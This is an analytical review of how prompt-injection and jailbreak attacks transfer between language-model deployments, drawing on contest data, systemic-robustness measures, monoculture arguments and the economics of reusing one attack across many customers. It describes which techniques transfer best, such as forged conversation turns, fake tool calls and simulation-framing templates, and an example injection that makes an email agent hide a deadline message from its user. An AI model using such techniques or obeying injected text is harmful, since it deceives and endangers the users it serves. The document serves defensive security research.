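Finally, the researchers took the shared suffix they had found on the defended Llama-3-8B and tried it unchanged on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that Meta released with a newer version of the defence. The suffix worked on 63.9% of the prompts, although the researchers had not used the second model in their search. The two models are closely related, since Meta built the second on Llama 3.1. Suffixes from the defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on it.

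## Transfer between deployments that differ

Yang and colleagues' suffix transferred from one defended Llama model to a close relative, but their Mistral and Qwen suffixes never worked on it. How far an attack transfers therefore seems to depend on what the two deployments share. They may run the same weights with different instructions or tools, a model and its fine-tuned or compressed copy, different models from the same family, or models from different developers. Transfer broadly weakens in that order, as one would expect, but the evidence for each case is uneven.

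### The same weights with other instructions or tools

The system prompt alone can change how many attacks a model resists. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with 100 different system prompts. They sent each version the same 2,622 messages, mostly jailbreak attempts. The success rate was 22.1% with the most protective system prompt and 79.6% with the least protective.

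These two rates put a ceiling on transfer. Suppose a share p_A of a fixed set of attacks works on deployment A, and a share p_B works on deployment B. The share that works on both can't exceed p_B, so

$$\Pr(\text{works on } B \mid \text{works on } A) \le \frac{p_B}{p_A}$$

Attacks succeeded 79.6% of the time against the weakest version and 22.1% against the strongest, so at most 28% of the attacks that beat the weakest could also have beaten the strongest. All of the attacks that beat the strongest could have beaten the weakest. An attacker who practises on a well-protected deployment therefore has a better chance of finding an attack that works on others. Helm and colleagues counted nearly any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so part of the gap between the two rates may come from how the system prompts changed the model's wording.

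*CounterSteer* (2026) provides more direct evidence on replayed attacks. It tested injections from an earlier challenge on models they weren't written for. The challenge's setup included two warnings against following instructions in the data, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. The attacks worked 7.0% of the time with both warnings, about 7% with either one alone, and 25.4% with neither.

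The short policy that Reflection added to its agent's instructions had a similar effect on several models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the policy cut the success rate of one fixed message from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 17.9% to 0.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a second set of tasks, the message still worked 11.6% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B. Reflection did not adapt the message to the policy, so these figures apply to an attacker who built the attack elsewhere. Attackers targeting the email company can subscribe and practise against the policy it gives all its customers, so only the instructions that individual customers add would be new to them.

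A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when Cisco switched reasoning on, although these were multi-turn tests, which don't measure reuse. None of these experiments replayed the same attacks on the same model while changing only its tools, although tools are one of the most obvious differences between customers' deployments.

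### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Light fine-tuning seems to do little to stop attacks from transferring between models. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prefixes made of artificial embeddings, a kind of attack that had failed to transfer between unrelated models. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters on three datasets, for up to 800 steps each, and saved a copy every 200 steps, which gave them 13 models including the original. Prefixes built on one model consistently worked on others, and many worked as well there as on the model they were built on.

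An ordinary text attack would probably survive this much fine-tuning at least as well, though Gupta and colleagues didn't test that. Yang and colleagues found a 63.9% success rate on Meta's defended model, which suggests the same. Both results involve small Llama models. A company that trains a large model extensively on its own data, or specifically against injections, might change the model more.

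There is even less direct evidence about compression. Reflection released Beam at full precision and in two compressed forms, and tested whether each refused harmful requests or steered the user elsewhere. The full-precision model did so 88.9% of the time, the 8-bit version 89.7% and the smallest version 88.5%. These nearly equal rates don't show that the same requests got through each time. The 11.1% that the original answered and the 11.5% that the smallest version answered could in principle have no requests in common, though they probably overlap heavily, since compression only rounds the weights. Running every prompt that got past the original on the compressed copies would show how many also work there, and would take little compute.

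### Models of the same family

An attack is much less certain to transfer between models in the same family than between deployments with the same weights, because a developer may train each family member separately. Reflection's fixed message succeeded in 17.9% of 949 tests on DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.9% on V4 Pro and none on V4.1 Flash. If 1,000 customers' deployments resembled those tests, an attacker could break about 179 of them with this message on V4 Flash, and almost none after an upgrade to V4.1 Flash. However, the message is the default attack of a public benchmark, so newer models may have learned to resist it in particular.

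A wider comparison uses attacks that contestants had built on other models. In Anthropic's July 2026 results on Gray Swan's benchmark, reproduced by Schneier on Security, the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Among Anthropic's own models, it was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. Every Claude model in the comparison did better than every rival, so the developer clearly matters, but models from the same developer also differ, and Luna's rate is more than twice Sol's. The two Gemini 4 models in Gray Swan's later tracker are much closer, at 2.3% for Argon and 2.5% for Carbon, according to UA.News.

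Sibling models with similar attack success rates may not be vulnerable to the same attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested this in an earlier Gray Swan competition by running attacks made on each model against the others. Attacks transferred especially well between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

By contrast, jailbreaks often failed to transfer between two older models from the same family. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on Llama-2-13B-Chat. To find out why they often failed, the researchers deleted parts of a prompt and measured how much each deletion changed the model's interpretation of the user's intent. In their example, an optimized suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on the smaller model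 but only 35% on the larger one, where the harmful words regained influence. The share for a jailbreak that another language model had written in ordinary prose also fell, from 67% to 43%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the search used to produce the attacks had overfitted them to the smaller model's parameters.

Skill in finding attacks can also transfer between models in the same family. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attacker model trained against GPT-5.6 Terra, but not against Sol, succeeded against Sol within ten attempts 7.3% of the time.

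Similar answers can be a better guide than a shared developer to which models are alike. Helm and colleagues compared 82 models by their answers to the same questions, then chose for each a defence that worked on another model. Taking the defence from the model with the most similar answers reduced jailbreaks by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for taking it from a model by the same developer. Under a stricter judge of success, the advantage was only 0.9 points. The experiment tested defences, but attacks may follow a similar pattern, especially if one developer trains its model on another's outputs.

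### Models from different developers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., March 2026) provides the most detailed evidence across developers. It describes a three-week contest in late 2025 in which 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of their roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%.

Each scenario began partway through an agent's task. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing email. The attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal this to the user. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as email or shopping, fifteen involved code, and eight had the agent operate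 a graphical interface.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, and Opus in 13 of them.

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on every contest model that could handle it, and also on Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Success depended heavily on which model the attack had originally beaten:

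| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The difference in success rates is enough to explain why attacks transfer poorly from weak models to strong ones. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the whole collection, 2.5% of the attacks worked on Opus and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the ceiling derived above, at most 2.5/45, or about 6%, of the attacks that worked on Gemini could also have worked on Opus. Any two models with such different success rates would show the same asymmetry, whether or not attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions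 and attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks, as Dziemian and colleagues suggest.

The strong transfer in the other direction is more informative. Only 16% of all collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with at least 44% of the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus. Those 44 may be unusually strong, as Dziemian and colleagues believe. They may also come from unusually easy scenarios, since participants broke Opus in only about a third of the scenarios. Comparing attacks that beat different models in the same scenario would help separate the two explanations.

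The 44% transfer rate is also higher than it looks, because attacks often failed when rerun even on the model they had originally succeeded against. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on a rerun was 50% or more, so some attacks may have worked nearly as well on a rival's model as on their original target. However, the sample was only 44 attacks, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and more if a few skilled participants wrote most of them.

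The contest gave attackers advantages they usually lack. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. An attacker who subscribes to the email company's service can learn which tools its assistant has, but not what is in each customer's mailbox. The organisers also switched off the developers' filters and, for most models, extended thinking.

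Participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to the next, which may have raised the transfer rates. If someone refined an attack on several weaker models before it beat Opus, its success on those models partly results from that refinement. The high transfer rates may be realistic for an attacker who wants a reusable email, since that attacker would refine it the same way, but they would overstate how well an attack built on Opus alone would transfer.

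Because the setup was generous to attackers, Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound may hold for how much attackers know, but more skilled attackers can exceed it. Help Net Security reports that on a replica of the contest, OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios outside its training set. Human attackers had succeeded in a small share of those scenarios.

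### Near-identical attacks

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for templates that attackers could reuse after changing a sentence or a few words. They converted each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked attacks whose similarity exceeded 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Five groups covered at least three scenarios each. The largest contained 63 attacks, all by one participant, that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

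The template's 63 successful attacks, spread across 21 scenarios and nine models, show that one person with one idea can compromise many agents with little rewriting. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates of this kind. The 63 attacks cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of scenario and model, so they don't show that one string worked in every scenario on every model. The count also leaves out failures, so the template's success rate can't be calculated from it.

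Gray Swan's earlier competition produced a better measure of reuse. Over a month in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 60,000 times. They could attack through the chat or through content that the agent read. In Gray Swan's ranking, success rates were between about 1.5% and 6.5%, depending on the model.

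*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used a stricter definition of near-identical attacks, requiring a similarity above 0.9, at least five scenarios and at least two models. It also reports that one template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. If an attacker sent it to agents built on Llama, with a goal suited to each, it would break about a third of them. All five models are now old. The two competitions also defined near-identical attacks differently, so their results can't show whether templates became more or less reusable between them.

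In both competitions, attacks that worked on robust models transferred best. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by one of the earlier competition's organisers, puts transfer at 15 to 50% depending on the model, and concludes that an injection that works on one agent probably affects the listener's own agents too. At those rates, a single injection would more often fail than work on a given agent. The conclusion is more reasonable if an attacker has several working injections and can try them all.

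Gray Swan held five more rounds of the later contest between early 2026 and August. Reflection also describes a new three-week bug bounty for injections against agents in software that companies sell. This should remove some of the contest's artificial conditions. The public results for newer models are mostly success rates, such as those in Gray Swan's tracker, rather than tables showing how well attacks on each model work on the others. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds the tracker's public tests itself and keeps editorial control. It also does private testing for AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

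### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta and colleagues argue that whether an attack can transfer between models depends on whether it alters the input or the model's internal representation of it. A model converts its input into this representation, a long list of numbers, and computes its answer from that. An attacker can alter the input, for example the words of an email, or add something directly to the representation, as the artificial embeddings do. They argue that altered inputs can transfer, but altered representations can transfer only if the models' representations are aligned.

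Their proof compares two simple networks that give the same answer to every input. The first computes w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second uses a matrix Q to transform the representation and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top}w, \qquad \tilde{w}\cdot\tilde{\phi}(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

An altered input has the same effect on both networks because they give the same output for every input. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal only if Q happens to preserve the effect of δ on the output.

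If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first network, the damage to the second averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times the damage to the first. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 1.6% of the damage to the first. δ is as likely to push the second network's output away from what the attacker wants as toward it.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained ten identically designed networks from different random starting points, then searched for one perturbation to make 20 pictures from one category look like another. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. Perturbations of the internal layers mostly failed on those networks, though they occasionally worked at the earliest layer.

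Measurements of language models fit the proof too. The researchers fed the same texts to pairs of models and scored how closely the resulting representations matched in direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. The fine-tuned copies of Llama scored above 0.9 with each other, while independently developed models scored below 0.05. On another measure, which ignores rotations, some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. These pairs resemble the two networks in the proof because their representations have similar structure but point in different directions.

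The account also explains why, in earlier research, adversarial pictures that jailbroke one vision-language model didn't work on others. In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, an adapter translates each picture into representations for the language model, and each model's adapter does this differently. When they skipped the adapter and optimized the representations directly, the attacks transferred. They didn't study models that process pictures and text together from the start. They warn that internal representations may converge as models grow, which would make such attacks more likely to transfer.

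Every attack in Dziemian and colleagues' contest altered the agent's input, so the account correctly allows for transfer. But it can't explain why attacks that succeeded against Opus worked on other models in up to 81% of tries, while none that succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. In the proof, transfer is perfect in both directions because the two networks give identical answers. Real models give different answers, partly because their developers trained them to resist different attacks and had different degrees of success.

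Gupta and colleagues found the same gap in their own text experiments. They built suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them without images on 14 others. The same suffix could work on every request to one model and on none to another, and suffixes tended to do better on models built on the same language model. Lin and colleagues' jailbreaks also changed only the input, but they lost their effect on a sibling model. An attack contained in the input can therefore transfer to other models, but that alone doesn't make transfer likely.

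Transfer also seems to depend on what the attack exploits. In *CounterSteer*'s replays, injections that forged conversation turns or tool calls made up 90 to 97% of the successes on two unrelated models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B. Injections that used encodings or other disguises to evade a detector worked only about 0.4% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that fake formatting and fake messages were among the strategies that transferred best, at around 30%.

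A plausible reason is that nearly all chat models learn to recognize markers of who is speaking, whereas a disguise built to fool one detector is useless against deployments without that detector. If so, switching some of the email company's customers to another developer's model would stop many hostile emails, but would protect less against one that convincingly imitates an instruction from the user.

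## Counting the attacks needed to break a pool of models

If no single email breaks every deployment, an attacker can send several different emails to all of them. To measure how many an attacker would need, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose *systemic adversarial robustness* (SAR), which is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool.

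The definition starts from one input x, such as a picture or a harmful request, and the set T_x of altered versions that the attacker may use. Let C(x′) be the set of models that give an unsafe answer to the altered input x′. For a pool of M models,

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_{V \subseteq T_x}\left\{\, |V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \ge (1-\delta)M \right\}$$

V is the attacker's collection of attacks, and a model counts as broken if at least one attack in V works on it. δ is the share of models the attacker may leave unbroken, so δ = 0 means the attacker must break them all. If no collection of attacks breaks enough models, SAR is 1 by convention.

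Each pool below has six models, and an attacker can break every model individually. An attacker who runs a separate search on each model therefore has a success rate of 100% in every pool.

| Pool of six models | Models broken by the best single attack | Attacks needed to break half | Attacks needed to break all | SAR for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Two groups of three, each with one shared weakness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2/6 |
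| One group of three with a shared weakness, and three models that share none | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4/6 |
| No shared weaknesses | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The success rate is the same for all of these pools. The best single attack also breaks the same number of models in each of the two middle pools, but breaking all six models takes twice as many attacks in one as in the other.

SAR has some limitations for the email company. It gives every model equal weight, even if one of them serves 900 of the 1,000 customers. It also counts attacks for a single input, but an attacker may need a new set of attacks for the next harmful request. Dividing by M also makes pools of different sizes hard to compare. One attack breaks every model in a pool of identical copies, yet SAR is 1/2 for two copies and 1/1,000 for 1,000 copies. How much searching an attacker must do depends on the number of attacks, not on the ratio.

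### Estimating the number

Finding the smallest collection of attacks that breaks every model in the pool is a version of *set cover*, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every required element. Here each attack is a set, and its elements are the models it breaks. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Testers also don't have a list of sets to start from, because they only learn which models an attack breaks by finding the attack and running it.

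Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore estimate the number with a greedy procedure:

1. Mark every model in the pool as unbroken.
2. Run a *joint attack*, a search for one input that breaks as many of the unbroken models as possible.
3. If the input breaks at least one of them, add it to the collection and remove the models it broke.
4. If it breaks none, pick one remaining model and attack it alone. If that works, keep the input and remove every model it breaks. Otherwise, set that model aside as unbreakable by this attack.
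5. Repeat until the collection has broken the target share, then divide the number of attacks by M. If the models run out first, return 1.

Choosing the most damaging attack at each step can overcount the attacks needed. Suppose attack A breaks models 1, 2 and 3, attack B breaks 4, 5 and 6, and attack C breaks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy procedure starts with C, because it breaks four models, then adds A to break model 3 and B to break model 6. This gives a count of three, although A and B alone break all six models.

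A theorem limits this waste. Let τ be the number of models the attacker must break, k* the true minimum number of attacks and k̂ the greedy count. Suppose that at every step the joint attack breaks at least a fraction α as many unbroken models as the best possible input would. Then, if the target is reachable at all,

$$k^* \;\le\; \hat{k} \;\le\; \left(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\right) k^*$$

Suppose the attacker must break r more models to reach the target. The k* best attacks would together break at least r more, so at least one of them must break at least r/k* more. The joint attack then breaks at least αr/k*. Each step therefore multiplies the number still to break by at most 1 − α/k*, so that number reaches zero after roughly (k*/α) ln τ steps.

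This guarantee is weak for small pools. With six models and a perfect joint attack (α = 1), the factor is 1 + ln 6, or about 2.8. If the minimum number of attacks needed is two, the procedure could return as many as five. If the minimum is three, the bound is above eight, which is no help because the procedure never returns more than six.

Nobody can observe α, which is the more serious difficulty. For a single model, any guaranteed α above zero would mean that the attack always finds a breaking input if one exists. An efficient attack that did this would solve neural-network verification, which is also NP-hard. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as "a decomposition rather than a certificate". The theorem bounds the error from choosing attacks greedily but not the error from searching for them badly.

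A weak attack search makes a pool of models look more diverse than it is. If the search misses an input that would break all six models and instead finds six inputs that each break one, the estimated SAR is 1 when the true value is 1/6. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that the models share weaknesses, because the tester has found attacks that break several of them at once. A high estimate could mean that the models share few weaknesses, that some of them are hard to break, or that the search was poor.

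For the same reason, the estimate doesn't give an upper bound on the harm from reuse. It shows that k̂ attacks are enough to break the target share of models, but fewer might be enough. The paper also states a result that would give an upper bound. Any number of greedy attacks will break at least 1 − e^(−α) times as many models as the best collection of the same size. With a perfect joint attack, that fraction is 63%, so if two greedy attacks break three models, no two attacks could break more than four. But this bound also depends on α.

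### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and three pools of 20 image classifiers. In the least diverse pool, the networks had the same design and training and differed only in their random starting points. The middle pool kept the same design but varied the training. The most diverse pool also varied the design. Sixteen of its networks were convolutional, a type suited to images, and the other two pools had none of these.

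With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the most diverse pool had a much higher SAR than the other two. It kept an advantage when the attacker could make larger changes. Some of that advantage may come from stronger individual models. The networks in the diverse pool averaged 99.2% accuracy, compared with 98.0% and 98.3% in the other pools. If they were also harder to break individually, the pool's SAR would be higher even with just as many shared weaknesses.

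In a second experiment, the researchers used *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. They trained a "teacher" network, had it label 240,000 pictures of digits, and trained all 20 networks of the diverse pool on those labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool (17 networks) fell substantially, but the success rate against individual networks barely changed, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the drop.

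The 20 networks may have become more alike because they all trained on the same 240,000 pictures, rather than because the teacher labelled those pictures. The teacher classified 99.5% of MNIST test pictures correctly, so most of its labels were probably the ones a person would have given. Training a second set of networks on the same pictures with human labels would separate the two explanations.

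### Language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then tested pools of open language models. One pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model. Another had eight models from five developers. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and then with versions trained on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 as well. For each harmful request, the joint attack searched for suffixes that would make every unbroken model likely to comply. The table gives the mean number of suffixes per request:

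| Pool | Share to break | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Opus outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | All | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models | Half | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Eight models | All | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

DeepSeek-R1's outputs had the larger effect on the eight-model pool and Opus's on the six-model pool, so neither teacher was consistently worse. The rows for breaking half of each pool may matter more for reuse than the effect of distillation, because even before distillation, one or two suffixes were usually enough to break half the models.

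In a pool of ten smaller language models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered SAR for 85% of the pool by 15.0%, while individual robustness (one minus the success rate) fell by 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier in training. Unlike in the digit experiment, the individual models also became easier to break.

SAR can fall because individual models get weaker, even if the models become no more alike. When the attack can't reach its target, the scoring rule sets SAR to 1, which for six models is the same as needing six attacks. Suppose one suffix breaks five of the models on some request and the sixth resists every attack. The request counts as needing six attacks. If further training weakens the sixth model enough for the same suffix to break it, the count drops to one, although the other five models haven't changed. If this happened on ten of a hundred requests, the mean count would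 fall by 0.5.

This matters most for the six-model pool, where the fall was largest. Its original members were base models, which had not yet had safety training. A base model may fail to give harmful help because it doesn't reliably answer questions, and training on a chatbot's outputs would teach it to answer. This could explain part of the fall from 3.258 to 1.728. Training each model on a different teacher's outputs would help show how much of the fall comes from sharing a teacher.

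The paper is also inconsistent. It gives the Claude teacher as Opus 4.6 in some places and 4.5 in others, and one table lists 100 harmful requests in the main test while another lists 25. It reports the same trend with other attack methods, but for one of them it plots 25 requests for the original models and 22 separately chosen requests for the distilled ones.

The results cover small pools of open models, and the main attack searched using the internal probabilities of every model in the pool. An outside attacker couldn't run this search directly on most commercial models, so they might need more attacks than the table shows, though a better search method could need fewer.

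### The monoculture argument

The worry behind SAR is much older than language models. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance had turned the world's computers into a monoculture. Windows then made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every machine had the same flaws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the report, had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings but described the report's conclusions as independent.

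Geer and colleagues distinguish between random faults and attacks. A spare computer protects against a random fault, because two machines rarely break down at the same moment, but not against an attack that works on both. They recommended using more than one kind of system, so that no single attack could work on every machine.

Others thought this too simple. Birman and Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture can be a sensible choice if software automatically varies the copies. Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, still called monoculture dangerous in *Software Monoculture* (2010), but thought it more important to invest in protecting the systems people already had.

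SAR helps show how much protection comes from using a few different systems. If the email company splits its 1,000 customers evenly between two models with no shared weakness, one hostile email can reach at most 500 of them. An attacker who finds a second email that works on the other model can reach all 1,000, so the split protects against total failure only by requiring roughly one more search. As with the law firm's assistants, the split also gives an attacker who needs only one victim a second model to try.

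Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe a different harm, which needs no attacker. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the next name on the same list. If it ranked the candidates itself, it might find a good candidate the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, but the two would hire better people if both ranked candidates themselves.

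Researchers disagree about how serious that is in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that every firm will exclude the same people, and warn against relying on a quick analogy with farming. Both papers are about ordinary decisions. The farming analogy fits better when an attacker is deliberately looking for a flaw to exploit everywhere, because the attacker then has the role that disease has in farming.

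### Different providers, similar mistakes

Geer and colleagues could reasonably assume that operating systems from different companies would have mostly different flaws. That assumption is weaker for AI models, because their developers train on overlapping data and sometimes on one another's outputs.

Even people working separately make similar mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson on independently written versions of one program. Twenty-four versions failed at least once, and many of them failed on the same inputs, significantly more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reviews two 2026 preprints that repeated the test with AI-written code and also found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Using several models still helped. In one preprint, a majority vote among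 three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

Whether two models come from the same developer is a poor predictor of whether they fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scores pairs of models on how much their failures overlap, with 0 meaning the overlap expected by chance. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80. Claude 3.0 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, also from different developers, scored 2.40, the highest among the weaker models.

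In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models with similar answers also make the same mistakes. They compared 38 models by how much space a compression program could save by storing two models' answers together, after correcting for how often each character appeared. They also measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance. This shared error averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. It barely differed when pairs were sorted by whether their answers had similar meanings. Even the least similar pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance, and the study doesn't show that choosing such pairs would make a system safer.

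Capability may matter more than the developer, but the evidence conflicts. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remainder was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate provider effect. In the code experiments, by contrast, the stronger models failed in more distinct ways.

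Ross and colleagues also calculate how much mixing models can help. Adding models averages out only the leftover behaviour that the models don't share. In this data, even an unlimited number of models would have left about half the variance of a single model.

These are all ordinary errors, and they can't be used to predict how many attacks a pool will withstand. Even if two models rarely fail together on ordinary inputs, an attacker can search for inputs that fool both. The digit classifiers made ordinary mistakes on about 2% of pictures or fewer, but the researchers found small changes that fooled several of them at once.

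*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested attacks directly. It compared 380 pairs drawn from 20 open models, measuring how similarly the two models in each pair represent ordinary prompts internally and how well strong jailbreaks transferred between them. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so a low similarity score didn't guarantee protection. The email company can use such a score to rule out candidates for a second model that closely resemble its first, but it would have to replay real attacks on the rest to find out whether any helps.

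## What an attack costs when it is used many times

If the email company splits its customers between two unrelated models, an attacker may need to find two hostile emails instead of one. Whether finding the second email deters attackers depends on how much the search costs and how many deployments they can spread that cost over.

### The work factor

Security engineers measure many protections by their *work factor*, the effort an attacker must spend to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers in this tradition assume attackers know how a system works and ask whether those attackers have the resources to break it. For example, an attacker who knows everything about a cipher except its 56-bit key must try about 2⁵⁵ keys (36 quadrillion) on average, and each extra bit doubles that number.

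That figure holds for each of a million users, because every user has a different key and guessing one doesn't help an attacker guess the next. But an attack that works on one deployment of an AI model may also work on others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak as "a reusable key".

Password security had the same problem. Websites store passwords in scrambled form. If they all scramble them the same way, an attacker can scramble a billion common passwords once and check the results against scrambled passwords stolen from any site. Careful sites add a different random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it, so the attacker has to repeat the work for every user.

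### When a reused attack pays

Let F be the search cost, v the delivery cost, s the share of deployments on which the finished attack succeeds, and b what the attacker gains from each success. An attacker who sends the attack to N deployments pays F + Nv, so the cost per deployment is

$$\frac{F}{N} + v$$

Each delivery brings in sb on average. The attacker's expected profit is therefore N(sb − v) − F, which is positive when

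$$N > \frac{F}{sb - v}$$

This assumes that sb is larger than v. Otherwise the attacker loses money on every delivery, and reaching more deployments only makes it worse.

Suppose F, the cost of finding the attack, is $278, roughly what FAR.AI spent for each universal jailbreak it found in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other values are invented for illustration: delivering the attack to one deployment costs one cent, the attack works on 30% of deployments, and each success is worth $1. Each delivery then earns 29 cents on average after its own cost, so the attack becomes profitable at 959 deployments.

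| Deployments | Cost per deployment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $278.01 | −$277.71 |
| 100 | $2.79 | −$249 |
| 959 | $0.30 | $0.11 |
| 1,000 | $0.29 | $12 |
| 10,000 | $0.04 | $2,622 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $289,722 |

The attack never pays against one deployment, because the attacker would spend $278.01 to gain at most $1. The email company's 1,000 customers are just enough to make it worthwhile. (FAR.AI's figure is for a jailbreak, and a working injection email could cost more or less to find.)

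If the attacker had to search again for every deployment, the attack would be profitable only if each victim were worth more than $278.01. A company that measured F on one deployment might conclude that no criminal would attempt it. When the attack is reused, F deters a profit-seeking attacker only if it exceeds N(sb − v), which is $290 for 1,000 deployments and $290,000 for a million.

The cost of finding an attack also does little to limit the harm from an attacker who can afford it. After spending $278 to find the attack, they can send it to all 1,000 customers for $10 more, and it succeeds against about 300 of them.

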